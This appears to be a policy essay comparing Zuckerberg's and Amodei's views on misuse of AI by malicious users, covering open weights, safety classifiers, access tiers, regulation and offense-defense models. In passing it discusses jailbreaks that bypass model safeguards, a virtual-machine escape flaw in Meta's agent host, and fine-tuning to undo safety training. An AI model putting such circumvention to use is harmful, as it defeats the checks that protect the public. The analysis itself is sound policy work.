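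In September 2026, Meta launched a personal agent, also called Muse, which runs on a virtual machine holding both the agent and the user's data, according to SecurityWeek's *Meta Launches Personal AI Agent, Muse, Emphasizes Safety and Privacy* (2026). In an interview that Huxiu's *扎克伯格谈Muse* (2026) translated, Zuckerberg said Meta still intended to add confidential machines. When the essay came out, Meta's existing assistant had much weaker privacy. Axios reported that Meta's policies let it train its systems on nearly every interaction, although the company had recently added an incognito mode.

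A private mode needn't remove every safeguard. Meta could still train the model to refuse, and a classifier could run inside the sealed machine and block dangerous answers without alerting anyone. But Meta would lose the chance to learn from users' conversations. Staff who could read them might notice someone asking forty harmless-looking questions over a month that together amount to a plan for growing a pathogen, or trying a hundred ways to get around a refusal. In private mode, one of those attempts might succeed without Meta finding out or learning how to prevent the next one.

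Meta would probably still have some information, such as who pays for the account and how much computing power it uses. The police could also seize the user's phone or question the user's friends, as they do with criminals who use WhatsApp. So privacy and policing conflict only partly, but it is hard to see how Meta could help the police much if the people they most want to investigate could simply switch on private mode.

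Meta could reduce the conflict by making the most dangerous abilities unavailable in private mode. Someone who wanted help with advanced virology or with breaking into computers would have to use the ordinary mode, perhaps after proving their identity. Most people would never notice the restriction, and their diary entries or conversations about a divorce would stay private. Zuckerberg doesn't discuss this option. He may fear that it would lead to wider exceptions, as companies that offer encryption have often had reason to.

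Malicious users can also attack the systems that host their agents. Koebler (2026) reports in *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse ‘VM Escape’ Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch* that, shortly before Muse launched, Meta rushed to fix a flaw that could have let a user break out of the virtual machine and reach sensitive internal databases. It is encouraging that Meta fixed the flaw in time, but Zuckerberg hopes to give such a machine to billions of people, and some of them will look for other flaws.

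### What Meta released after the essay

Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would "resume releasing some open source models soon", and by mid-October it had released two. On the day of the essay, Meta announced the small Muse Glimmer and said, according to Axios, that it would publish the weights of a version of Muse Spark 1.2 "in coming weeks". It published them as Muse Spark Open on October 15, a little over nine weeks later.

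In the meantime, Meta had moved on to better models. Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 on September 2 and wouldn't say whether it would publish the weights. On October 12, Meta released Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, which it presented in *Muse Wonder* (2026) as its most capable models. Outside developers could use Muse Wonder through Meta's servers, but Meta offered Muse Wonder Full only to subscribers to its coding product, Muse Code, according to Keverenge (2026) in *Meta wants Muse to keep up with ChatGPT and Gemini*.

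Forlini (2026) notes in *Meta's Muse models reach the AI frontier* that Vals, an independent testing firm, ranked Muse Wonder first on its cybersecurity tests. Pogorelec reports that Meta trained the model to refuse requests that would assist harmful acts while still helping with defensive work, such as finding flaws in code. That distinction is hard to enforce, since a program's owner and an attacker may both ask the model to search it for the same flaws. But Meta can at least try to enforce it when the model runs on Meta's own servers, and can correct its mistakes there.

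Within four days in October, Meta offered its best flaw-finding model only through its own servers and published the weights of an older one. Zuckerberg didn't propose delaying the release of weights in the essay, but such a delay may protect people better than some of the measures he did propose. It gives defenders some weeks to use a model, or a better one, on their own systems before attackers can run it without supervision. The protection is limited, because attackers can also pay for the hosted model and try to get around its refusals.

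Muse Spark Open is a capable model, built for coding and for long tasks that an agent carries out by itself. Meta says it runs at home on two linked Mac Studio computers, which are expensive for a teenager but not for a criminal gang. People without the hardware can rent the model from several cloud companies, which may or may not watch for misuse. Meta added safety training because the weights would be public, and said the model met the release thresholds in the company's framework for the most severe risks. It published detailed results with the model and promised a full evaluation report soon. In the same announcement, Meta told users which software to use to train the model further. Further training helps honest developers, but it is also how someone would try to undo the safety training.

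Meta's announcement of the release doesn't mention the board. If the independent directors reviewed Muse Spark Open against criteria they had approved, the review would have been an early test of the arrangement Zuckerberg announced in August and a chance to show the public how it works.

Zuckerberg hadn't softened his general position by then. Forlini reports that in an October interview with the *Financial Times*, he again rejected a coordinated slowdown among AI companies. A slowdown would give defenders more time to repair their systems before attackers got better models, but it works poorly if one leading company refuses to take part. Zuckerberg's refusal also means that his competitors lose more by waiting.

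## Amodei's "Machines of Loving Grace" (2024) and "The Adolescence of Technology" (2026)

Zuckerberg asked for humility about biological weapons and left the details to the government. Amodei, a biologist before he went into AI, thinks such weapons are the worst use a malicious user could make of it, and his views on safeguards, laws and release mostly follow from that. *Machines of Loving Grace*, from October 2024, contains almost nothing about malicious users, while *The Adolescence of Technology*, from January 2026, gives them one of its five main sections.

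### The risks he set aside in 2024

Amodei begins the 2024 essay by explaining why he usually talks about risks instead of benefits. He thinks market forces will deliver many of the benefits whatever he does, while people can still change how large the risks are. He also wants to avoid sounding like a propagandist for his own company, or like a prophet. But he thinks people need hope as well as fear, so he describes a world in which everything goes right.

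"Machines of Loving Grace" sets aside what could go wrong, including malicious users and rogue AI. This is reasonable for an essay about benefits, but it makes Amodei's forecasts conditional. He predicts what powerful AI could do for medicine if nobody first uses it to kill large numbers of people, and he doesn't estimate how likely such an attack is.

Amodei does assume one safeguard in passing. In a list of things that might slow AI down, he says that people can't reach some goals without breaking laws or hurting someone, and that an aligned AI wouldn't want to do that. On this view, an aligned AI would refuse to help a poisoner. Zuckerberg defines alignment as the AI sharing its user's goals, with no such limit.

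Amodei's account of medicine also bears on defense. He predicts that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10, and that doctors could then prevent or treat nearly all "natural" infectious disease, which excludes engineered diseases. He doesn't expect faster progress because, however capable the AI is, cells and animals grow at their own speed, trials take time, and patients have to agree to take the medicine. He thinks regulators should arguably have approved the Covid mRNA vaccines in about two months instead of nine.

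An engineered virus could kill a great many people in two months, and an attacker doesn't need clinical trials before releasing one. Much of the defender's work, however, goes at a speed that AI can't change. The 2024 essay therefore already contains a reason to doubt symmetric defense in biology, though Amodei didn't draw that conclusion until 2026.

### Entente restricts states

Amodei calls his plan for a coalition of democracies an "entente strategy", a name he took from a forthcoming RAND paper. The coalition would keep chips and chip-making equipment from its rivals, secure its own supply chain and build AI quickly. It would use its lead, even a temporary one, to achieve military superiority, and would offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported it. Amodei compares the offer to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that gave other countries civilian nuclear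 technology. He hopes that rivals would eventually stop competing and accept the offer.

The restrictions in this plan all apply to states, but an individual who wants to poison a city needs only some time on someone else's chips. Sharing the benefits with more countries would bring in more malicious users, because each new member country has some.

Atoms for Peace is a mixed precedent, too. India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes and that used heavy water from the United States. A coalition that hosted its shared models could at least cut off a member that misused them.

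Amodei's entente strategy seems to require democracies to keep their best models closed, though he never says so. If a company in one of these democracies published its model's weights, a rival could download a model that it lacked the chips to train, but it would still need chips to run the model on a large scale. "Machines of Loving Grace" doesn't discuss open release or whether a developer should turn some users away. When Amodei asks who will have access, he means access to cures and economic growth, and he worries about poor countries and people who refuse new medicine.

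Amodei comes closest to promising everyone an AI when he writes about dictatorships. Srđa Popović helped to topple Slobodan Milošević in Serbia and has written about how protesters can take power away from a regime. Amodei imagines a superhuman version of him in everyone's pocket, one that dictators would be "powerless to block or censor". The developer could presumably still refuse to help someone build a bomb. But it would have to distinguish protest organisers from terrorists in a country where the police call both terrorists, and it would have to do this over a channel designed to defeat monitoring.

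### Ability and motive

"The Adolescence of Technology" treats the genius in everyone's pocket as a threat too. Amodei supposes that developers have solved the problem of rogue AI, so that AI does what people ask, and then considers what malicious people would ask it to do. He starts from the computer scientist Bill Joy's warning, 25 years earlier, that new technologies would bring mass destruction within reach of individuals. Killing on that scale takes both motive and ability, and few people have had the ability.

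Amodei adds that the ability and the desire to kill on a large scale may be negatively correlated. Someone who could release a plague today probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career, a disciplined personality and a lot to lose. Such a person seldom wants to kill millions of strangers, while a disturbed loner who might want to lacks the ability. Amodei made part of this argument in a 2024 footnote, where he remarked that the average psychopath probably has poor prospects and poor impulse control and spends a lot of time in prison.

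An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose a country has 300 million people, of whom 30,000 know how to make a dangerous pathogen, and one person in a million wants to kill as many people as possible. If skill and malice are unrelated, the expected number of people with both is 0.03, so the country probably has none. If they are negatively correlated, the number is even lower. If everyone then gets an AI that supplies the skill, the number rises to 300, even though nobody has become more malicious.

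The exceptions Amodei mentions include Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician who sent bombs by post and evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years, and Bruce Ivins, the biodefense researcher who seems to have been behind the anthrax letters of 2001. He also discusses Aum Shinrikyo, whose biologist, Seiichi Endo, had trained in virology and tried to produce anthrax and Ebola. (Amodei calls Endo the cult's leader, but that was Shoko Asahara.) None of them used a contagious agent, and Amodei thinks this is because even they couldn't make or obtain one.

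Researchers have found that many terrorists are relatively well educated, which seems to count against Amodei's argument. He replies that if attacks are difficult, the people who succeed will be capable, even if most who would like to try are not. He predicts that once AI removed the difficulty, less capable people would start to appear among the attackers, as they already do in school shootings.

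Amodei compares AI to technical support that helps someone who knows little about computers fix a complicated fault, except that the help would last for weeks or months. He agrees with LeCun's point about rocket engines, that practical know-how is the obstacle, but he expects AI to supply it.

The evidence Amodei gives falls short of his scenario. The doubled or tripled chance of success in Anthropic's 2025 tests could still be small. By January 2026 he thought that models without safeguards were probably close to being able to guide someone with a degree in science or engineering, but not in biology, through the whole process of making a bioweapon. Such a person isn't the undisciplined loner in his argument, so AI at that stage would weaken the link between skill and restraint but not break it.

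He also describes a more remote danger, mirror life. Scientists might build organisms from mirror images of the molecules that make up all known life. Existing enzymes might be unable to digest these organisms, so they could spread without limit. A 2024 report concluded that mirror bacteria were plausible within one to a few decades, and Amodei fears that a far more capable AI could shorten that timeline. This is his most speculative example, and the argument about ability and motive doesn't depend on it.

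### The objections he answers

Sceptics told Anthropic in 2023 that Google already had all the necessary information. Amodei replies that this was never true, because anyone can look up a genome but certain key steps and much practical knowledge aren't online. He says the sceptics then argued that AI helped only with theory and not with a whole project, which the 2025 measurements made harder to maintain. He thinks that in both objections the sceptics underestimate how quickly the models improve. That's a fair reply to someone who assumes an old test result will always hold, but a trend doesn't show that AI can help with the remaining steps.

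Another objection is that society can block bioweapons by other means, above all by screening orders for synthetic DNA. Amodei supports requiring this screening by law, which the United States did not do as of January 2026. He cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 suppliers fulfilled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 flu. He thinks screening should supplement AI safeguards rather than replace them, which seems right, since each could catch someone the other missed.

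The objection Amodei takes most seriously is one he says he has rarely seen raised, that bad actors might simply not use the ability. A germ could infect the person who releases it, is hard to aim at particular people, and doesn't suit the military fantasies of many killers. The work would also take months, and most disturbed people may lack the patience. In a footnote, he adds that murderers seem to follow fashions. Serial killing was common in the 1970s and 1980s and mass shootings later, with no change in technology to explain the shift.

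The anthrax case gives this objection some support. Whoever sent the first letters included a note telling the recipients to take penicillin, which someone trying to kill as many people as possible wouldn't do. The sender had rare skill and a grievance but still used the weapon on a small scale.

Amodei calls this "very flimsy protection" because motives change, and even an extremely rare motive "only has to materialize once". Ideological terrorists can be very patient, as the September 11 hijackers were. Advances in biology might also create a new motive by making it possible to target people of a particular ancestry.

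Suppose that only one in a hundred of the invented country's 300 malicious people would spend months on a pathogen. That leaves three attempts, and if each has a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 14%. But if only one in ten thousand would persist, the expected number of attempts is 0.03, the same as the number of dangerous people before AI. So whether the objection defeats the argument depends on what share of malicious people would persist, which nobody knows. Amodei doesn't claim to know it, and he would bet against an attack happening immediately once many people could carry one out. He thinks the risk becomes serious when added up over millions of people and a few years. With millions of lives at stake, it makes sense to take precautions before anyone knows that share.

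### Refusals, laws and vaccines

Kahn recommended the essay more for its remedies than for its warnings. Amodei proposes three remedies against malicious users, starting with safeguards that companies can apply to their own models. Anthropic trains Claude on a "constitution", a document made up mostly of general principles that also absolutely forbids a few things, including help with biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. Since mid-2025, Anthropic has also run classifiers that block answers about bioweapons, which add the cost of up to nearly 5% mentioned earlier.

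Amodei says these classifiers have generally held up well, even against sophisticated attacks. People who try to break them sometimes celebrate extracting a single fact, such as a virus's genome, but he is trying to prevent months of step-by-step help. If a filter missed one dangerous answer in five and a novice needed ten such answers, all ten would get through only about once in ten million tries, assuming the misses were independent. They aren't, because a trick that works once will often work again, so Anthropic's researchers look especially for "universal" jailbreaks, which bypass a model's safeguards in general.

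Other companies had no obligation to do the same. Amodei feared a prisoner's dilemma in which each company could save money by removing its classifier, while the public would bear most of the harm from any resulting attack. His second remedy was therefore law. He wanted to start with transparency laws such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which require large AI companies to disclose their safety practices. He wanted narrower laws to follow once the risks were clearer, and thought the time for one on bioweapons might be near.

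Disclosure alone does little to stop a poisoner, who can use the least careful company's model. The two state laws also exempt any company with less than $500 million in annual revenue. Amodei defends the exemption as sparing firms unlikely to build the most advanced models, but a small firm might build one capable of helping someone make a bioweapon, particularly as the technology gets cheaper.

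Amodei doubts that countries will cooperate on most AI questions, but he makes an exception for bioterrorism because "even dictatorships do not want massive bioterrorist attacks". The governments that the entente strategy would exclude are therefore possible partners against malicious users.

The third remedy is defense against the attack itself. Amodei's list includes early detection, rapid vaccines, better protective equipment, and cleaning indoor air, for instance by disinfecting it with far-UVC, a kind of ultraviolet light. Governments could also promise in advance to buy masks and respirators at an agreed price in an emergency, which would give suppliers a reason to stockpile them. Amodei still thinks "our expectations on the defensive side should be limited", because a pathogen usually spreads faster than people can organise a response. He expects prevention to be the main line of defense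 until new technology changes this.

This argument rejects symmetric defense in biology. It may be slightly too pessimistic, because it applies mainly to defenses that start after the attack. Clean air in a school protects the children before anyone knows a new virus exists. But equipping enough buildings would take years, and people would still infect one another at home, so clean air doesn't remove the need for safeguards in the meantime.

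Amodei is more hopeful about computer security, although AI-led cyberattacks have already happened. He spends less time on it because cyberattacks are much less likely to kill people, and because defense has at least some hope of keeping up with attack, or even getting ahead, "if we invest in it properly". That condition separates him from Zuckerberg, who expects widespread access to make everyone safer.

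### When a balance of power helps

Seven months before Zuckerberg published his theory, Amodei discussed the idea that many AI systems could keep one another in check. He was writing about AI that goes wrong by itself, and he gave two reasons the checks might fail. Companies train their models in similar ways, so the models may fail in similar ways. A few bad models might also exploit technologies that favour the attacker, and good AIs wouldn't always be able to defend against them. The second reason also applies to a malicious person with an obedient AI.

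Yet Amodei relies on a balance of power against dictators. He says that nobody can counter an autocracy's drones or hackers without comparably powerful AI, so he wants democracies to have it. A footnote explains that to seize power, an actor has to become stronger than everyone else combined, so the danger comes from the strongest, and others can resist by staying strong. But someone who only wants to destroy can be weak if destruction is much easier than defense, so that threat comes from the most numerous actors, who are likely to be small.

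This is a better account of the problem than Zuckerberg's, which treats a tyrant and a terrorist as two cases of too much power in one place. Giving everyone the same AI might restrain the tyrant, but it would also let more people become effective terrorists.

### Silence on open models

Amodei doesn't mention open models in the 2026 essay, which is a large omission. He worries that companies might remove their classifiers to save money, but he leaves out the simpler case of a user who downloads the weights and runs the model without a classifier.

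Amodei's argument implies that if a model could guide an average person through making a bioweapon, and safeguards are the main protection, its developer shouldn't publish the weights unless the safeguards survive publication. He may have left this unstated to avoid a fight, since people like LeCun had already accused him of trying to outlaw open models, or he may have thought that open models weren't yet good enough to matter. Under the mandatory tests he called for in July 2026, developers could still openly release any model that passed.

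### Mythos for some and Fable for everyone

Anthropic had to decide who should have a dangerous ability in April 2026, when it finished Claude Mythos Preview. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that the company described the model in a 244-page document, the first it had published for a model it was not selling. It gave access to a consortium called Project Glasswing so that members could repair their software first. About 150 organisations received the preview, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly* (2026).

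Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public about two months later. Its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that the two are the same model with different safeguards. When someone asks Fable 5 about certain subjects, such as some kinds of hacking, a weaker model answers instead. Mythos 5 lacks some of these restrictions, and Anthropic, in collaboration with the American government, at first offered it only to a small group of people who defend computer systems and infrastructure.

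This arrangement gives defenders two advantages. They had the April model before the public had anything comparable, and they can still use Mythos for tasks that aren't available to the general public through Fable. Zuckerberg wants defenders to have better models "in some cases", and this is roughly how a company would provide them, although someone has to decide who counts as a defender.

It also inconveniences innocent people. Anthropic said that Fable's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions and sometimes caught harmless requests. Suppose they trigger in 4% of sessions, and one session in 10,000 is malicious. Then at least 399 of every 400 triggers affect someone who meant no harm. Most of these people lose little, since they still get an answer from a good model, but a volunteer who maintains free software might need the help that Fable withholds.

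By November, Anthropic had made it easier to qualify for Mythos. *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) invited organisations doing beneficial work in computer security or biomedical research to apply through verification programs. That should help a hospital or university more than the lone volunteer, who may not belong to any organisation.

### From disclosure to the power to block a model

Mythos also changed what Amodei wanted from governments. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he wrote that the risks were now "clearly here" and that transparency was no longer enough. He proposed regulating AI somewhat as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. Qualified outsiders would test every model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power for dangers involving cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and AI research that could speed up the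 other three. The government could block models that posed unacceptable risks.

Amodei wants to confine this power to those four risks and protect it against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. The restriction on foreigners that LeCun attacked the same month shows why these limits matter.

Amodei says the government should be able to reverse a release as well as block it. An aviation authority can ground an aircraft that has already flown, and a government could order a company to switch off a hosted model. It couldn't recall an open model this way, so it would have to rely on the test before release. Amodei doesn't mention open models here either, but he does ask developers of advanced models to protect their weights from theft, which has little point for a company that plans to publish them.

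This essay brings back the entente as a global coalition that also addresses misuse by individuals. Police and intelligence agencies in member countries would work together to track and disrupt such misuse, including terrorists' attempts to build biological weapons with AI. Amodei adds in a footnote that severe biological risks might call for stricter rules than the ones he proposes.

Amodei proposes that anyone facing legal or regulatory action by the government should have access to AI at least as capable as the AI the government uses in that case. Like Zuckerberg, who gives the example of a superintelligent lawyer, Amodei favours equal access in legal disputes, but he doesn't extend it to biology.

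### The pause on general release

In January 2026 Amodei called stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". By September he was asking the whole industry to slow down, amid growing fears of misuse, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development* (2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, he still rejects a complete halt, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

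The November essay describes two delays, and most headlines were about the one in training. Anthropic put off training its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that no particular incident prompted this. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) explains that the extra time is for alignment and security, including protecting the weights. Protecting the weights matters for misuse because someone who stole them could run the model without any classifier.

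The other delay is aimed at malicious users. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models "until we can improve our misuse classifiers". The company had found that the classifiers were not good enough for more capable models. It had released Fable 5.2 to everyone three weeks before the essay, so the pause presumably applies to later models.

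Ten months earlier, Amodei had described the classifiers against bioweapons as highly robust. Both statements can be true, because a stronger model gives more dangerous help when the classifiers fail, so they have to fail less often. But the statements show how quickly an adequate safeguard can become inadequate. They also show a company holding back a finished product until the defenses are ready, which Zuckerberg's plan never requires.

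If only Anthropic pauses, a malicious user who can't get its next model may find a competitor's model that is nearly as good. Amodei hopes for a "Race to the Top", in which other companies copy good practices because job candidates and customers ask for them. He also wants legislation, presumably because he doesn't expect this to be enough. Zuckerberg had refused to join a coordinated slowdown the month before.

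### Concentrated power and commercial interest

Zuckerberg would call this centralization, and he would be partly right. Anthropic decides which organisations may use Mythos, and for a time it had a model that could break into much of the world's software while most of the world had no access to it. The Dutch blogger Vonk, who used an Anthropic model to help write his comment on the September essay, complains in *Anthropic wants to slow AI down* (2026) about the wide gap between public models and those in the laboratories. A longer delay before release would probably widen that gap.

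Amodei accepts some of this criticism. In "The Adolescence of Technology," he ranks AI companies among the actors most likely to misuse AI to seize power, after China's Communist Party, the democracies that lead in AI, and undemocratic countries with large data centers. He admits this is "somewhat awkward" to say as the head of one. He wants outsiders to watch the companies closely, and suggests the companies publicly promise not to take steps such as building military hardware in secret. He also warns that overreacting to AI terrorism could lead to a surveillance state.

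In his June essay, Amodei proposes dividing power over AI instead of spreading it to everyone. He argues that neither governments nor companies can safely have complete control, so each needs checks. His examples for companies include Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission. Outside tests and a government veto would be stronger checks, because Anthropic designed the trust itself. Johnson reports that by November the company had also given outside evaluators, including METR and SecureBio, access to its models much like an employee's. These measures make it harder for a company to secretly keep a dangerous model to itself, but they don't give ordinary users a say in which requests Claude refuses.

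Other critics accuse Amodei of stoking fear to protect his market position or slow his competitors. Ojha describes this familiar charge in *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI* and rejects it. Amodei does gain from rules that make open release harder, and testing costs a rich company proportionately less than a poor one. He replies that classifiers cut into Anthropic's profit margins, that the company helped to write exemptions for smaller firms into the transparency laws, and that it has often given up revenue for its mission. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who has followed these decisions closely, writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage and sometimes doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes leave it no choice.

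The November pause doesn't settle the matter. According to Nolan, Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, so investors evidently didn't think caution would ruin the company. But a day's trading is poor evidence of anyone's motives, and a company that only wanted to sell more would be unlikely to delay its own products.

Amodei's position on liability is harder to explain as self-interest. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes and agrees with, Amodei says that AI companies should be responsible for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with every AI law. Under that rule, a developer that built its filter carelessly could share the blame with the poisoner it helped. Andreessen's firm would exempt developers of open models from most of this responsibility. Anthropic would be an attractive company to sue because it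 has far more money than most developers.

The most uncomfortable criticism comes from people who share Amodei's fears. Nolan reports that more than 100 protesters gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading. They wanted to ban the use of AI to build more capable AI, but their complaint also applies to malicious users. If open models trail the leading ones by less than a year, every advance Anthropic makes may let a poisoner download something similar sooner. Amodei usually answers that others would build the same thing nearly as fast, but he concedes in the November essay that being ahead "accelerates the field".

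## When equal access to AI favors defenders

Amodei and Zuckerberg disagree about what happens when a hospital and the gang attacking it have the same AI. Neither can be right about every kind of attack, because symmetric defense needs conditions that hold for some attacks and fail for others. Suppose a new model can find flaws in hospital software, and anyone can use it from Monday. Patients are as safe as before if:

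- the hospital or its software supplier gets the model early enough to repair the flaws before the gang uses them;
- somebody actually installs the repairs;
- the hospital can see an attack coming, or at least notice one in progress;
- the protection reaches most hospitals, since the gang will look for the weakest;
- a hospital that the gang does break into can recover, for instance by restoring its records from a backup.

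Strength in one of these can make up for weakness in another. A bank that can reverse any payment within a day needs less warning of a theft. But nothing can bring back the people an epidemic kills, so a defense against mass killing has to do much better at everything that comes before recovery.

Defenders often fail to install the repairs. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, describe "trailing-edge organizations", which run old software and employ few security staff. They cite a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, and only 19% had trained any staff in security in the past year. Most updates cost nothing, so lack of access wasn't the problem. An AI that installed the updates itself would help if businesses allowed it to.

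Murphy and Stone think many of these organizations have escaped attack because there are more vulnerable companies than skilled criminals. AI makes each attack easier, so criminals can attack the rest. A small firm could be in more danger than before even though it has the same AI as everyone else.

### The same model in different hands

Two people with the same model can have very different amounts of power. If a ransomware gang can outbid a clinic for computing power, the clinic may also be unable to pay people to install security patches. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls, makes a similar point about countries, concluding that the defensive benefit goes to "those who can access, afford and operate the most capable systems".

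Legal authority helps defenders, but their responsibility for keeping systems safe slows them down. A court can order a bank to freeze a thief's account, which a private citizen can't do however capable their AI is. But a hospital has to make sure a repair won't switch off a ventilator, while a gang can try a thousand attacks and ignore the ones that fail. *The Adversarial Discount* (Bono, 2026) argues that this difference would remain even if defenders used AI to attack their own systems, because they would still have to safely fix each flaw they found.

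Zuckerberg expects defenders to have more computing power and sometimes better models. These advantages help only if more intelligence lets defenders finish their work in time. For example, *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) suggests that even a very capable AI for predicting proteins may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that a somewhat weaker model helped to design. A lead in models can also disappear, because attackers' models may become about as good at a task as any model can be.

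### How small chances add up

Suppose n people attempt some kind of attack in a year, each with an independent probability q of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − q)^n, the calculation used earlier for Miotti's objection. If q = 0.001, that chance is about 63% when n = 1,000 and about 1% when n = 10. These numbers are invented, but they help separate the effects of better defense from those of restricted access.

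A defense that stops 99.9% of attempts can be excellent or hopeless, depending on the damage from the remaining 0.1%. If the attack is fraud, an average of one attempt a year would succeed, and if it cost the victim $20,000, a bank could easily refund the money. If each success started a pandemic that killed a million people, the same defense would leave a 63% chance of a pandemic within the year.

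Better defense lowers q, and restricted access lowers n. Cutting either to a tenth reduces the 63% to about 10%. If 1,000 people still tried, q would have to fall to one in 100,000 for defense alone to reduce the risk to 1%. But a lower q protects people from every attacker, including those who use a foreign model or no AI at all. Restriction works only on attackers who need the model and can't get a similar one elsewhere, but it takes effect immediately and doesn't require every hospital to install anything.

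Restricting access to a model can also help attackers by taking it away from defenders. Suppose a restriction cuts the number of attempts from 1,000 to 100, but the people who maintain software lose the model too, so q, the chance that each attempt succeeds, rises from 0.001 to 0.005. The risk then falls from 63% to about 39%. If q rises to 0.01 instead, the risk stays at about 63%. Such a rise could easily happen in computer security, where attackers and defenders use the same tool to look for the same flaws. It is less likely in biology, because few members of the public develop vaccines, and a government could give the model to the laboratories that do.

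Even an effective restriction mostly delays a successful attempt. With ten attempts a year, the annual risk is only 1%, but over a century there are 1,000 attempts, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%. The delay is valuable if people use it to lower q, the chance that any one attempt succeeds.

Real attempts aren't independent, either. A thousand fraudsters who copy the same trick will tend to succeed or fail together. In the extreme case, there is a 0.1% chance that the trick works for all of them and a 99.9% chance that it works for none. The average number of successes is still one, but banks would find a rare loss from a thousand simultaneous frauds harder to absorb than a steady series of single thefts. For attempts to start a pandemic, the correlation would help defenders, since the first success does most of the damage and correlation makes it less likely that any attempt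 succeeds.

### When both sides get better

Giving everyone better AI changes both attack and defense. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) found that when attackers and defenders both invest more, the increase can help the attacker at first and the defender later.

Their simplest example concerns zero days, which are software flaws that an attacker knows about and the developers don't. A system has N flaws. The attacker finds A of them at random, and the defender independently finds D at random and repairs them. On average, the attacker is left with A × (N − D)/N usable flaws.

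If a system has 100 flaws and the attacker and defender each find 10, the defender will have repaired about one of the attacker's 10, leaving about 9 to exploit. If better AI lets each side find 50, the attacker can exploit about 25. At 90 each, the number falls back to about 9, and it reaches zero when both sides find every flaw. Equal improvement makes the defender worse off until each side can find half the flaws, and better off after that.

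This is the best support for Zuckerberg's claim that everyone would be safer if everyone had a cybersecurity superintelligence. It also suggests that security could get worse before it improves, as Wroe feared. Giving defenders a model first can make the transition safer. If the defender has found 90 of 100 flaws by the time the attacker has found 10, the attacker can expect only one of those 10 to be usable.

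Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in ground invasions, where a small defending army leaves gaps in its line but a large enough one can hold the whole border. The defender wins in the end only if fully protecting a point stops an attack there, the defender can protect every point, and an attack that fails at every point also fails as a whole.

Missile defense probably doesn't meet these requirements. Suppose the defender fires one interceptor at each missile, and each interceptor has a 90% chance of hitting. On average, one missile gets through out of 10, and ten get through out of 100. Firing more interceptors at each missile would help, but they could eventually get in one another's way, so a solid wall of them seems unlikely. Increasing both sides' arsenals therefore keeps helping the attacker.

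They left attacks with pathogens to future work, but their requirements suggest why pathogens are hard to defend against. Defenders have to protect people, and a vaccine works against only one pathogen or a few related ones, so an attacker can choose a pathogen that nobody has a vaccine for. Clean indoor air is a more general defense because it works against many airborne pathogens, including new ones.

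The software example also assumes that no new flaws appear, but programmers, and now AI, keep writing new code. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect defense to win in the long run only if defenders find flaws faster than new ones appear. On the other hand, if both sides use the same tools, they will more often find the same flaws, and the defender can repair those. This is a better argument for giving defenders the same model attackers have than any that Andreessen or LeCun gave.

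### Defenses that never finish

In *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, Majumdar and Chavan (2026) proved a related result about protecting AI systems themselves, for example against jailbreaks. They assume that repairs work and last, and that in every round of testing, the defender has at least a fixed chance ε of finding each remaining attack. If there are N possible attacks, the chance that any remain after t rounds is at most N(1 − ε)^t. With 1,000 attacks and a 5% chance of finding each one per round, about 230 rounds are enough to be 99% sure that all of them are blocked.

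The result changes if new attacks keep appearing, as they do when developers let a model read longer conversations or use more tools. The defender still blocks each attack eventually, but there can always be another it hasn't blocked yet, and a persistent attacker needs only one. Majumdar and Chavan also show in simulations that faster repair can shorten a break-in without making it less likely. This helps a shop whose website is down much more than a patient whose medical records are already for sale.

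Attackers also respond to what defenders do. Bono writes the chance of a break-in as q = q₀h / (q₀h + (1 − q₀)(1 + E)), where q₀ is the chance before either side uses AI, h is how much AI strengthens the attack, and E is how effective the defender's AI is. If the chance starts at 10%, a defender who adopts AI with an effectiveness of 4 cuts it to about 2%. If the attacker then uses AI to make the attack three times as potent and halve the defense's effectiveness, the chance returns to 10%, even though both sides have spent money. With slightly different numbers, the defender could end up better or worse off than at the start.

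The outcome in Bono's analysis depends heavily on whether defenders share what they learn. An organization with many systems to protect has to spread its effort, and without sharing, its protection can become negligible as the number of systems grows. If a warning from one system fully informs the defense of all the others, the attacker gains nothing from having more targets. But a hospital that pays to report an attack mostly helps other hospitals, so hospitals will probably report too little. They may also overspend on private defenses that only divert the gang to other hospitals. Bono argues for these last two points informally, without deriving them from the mathematics.

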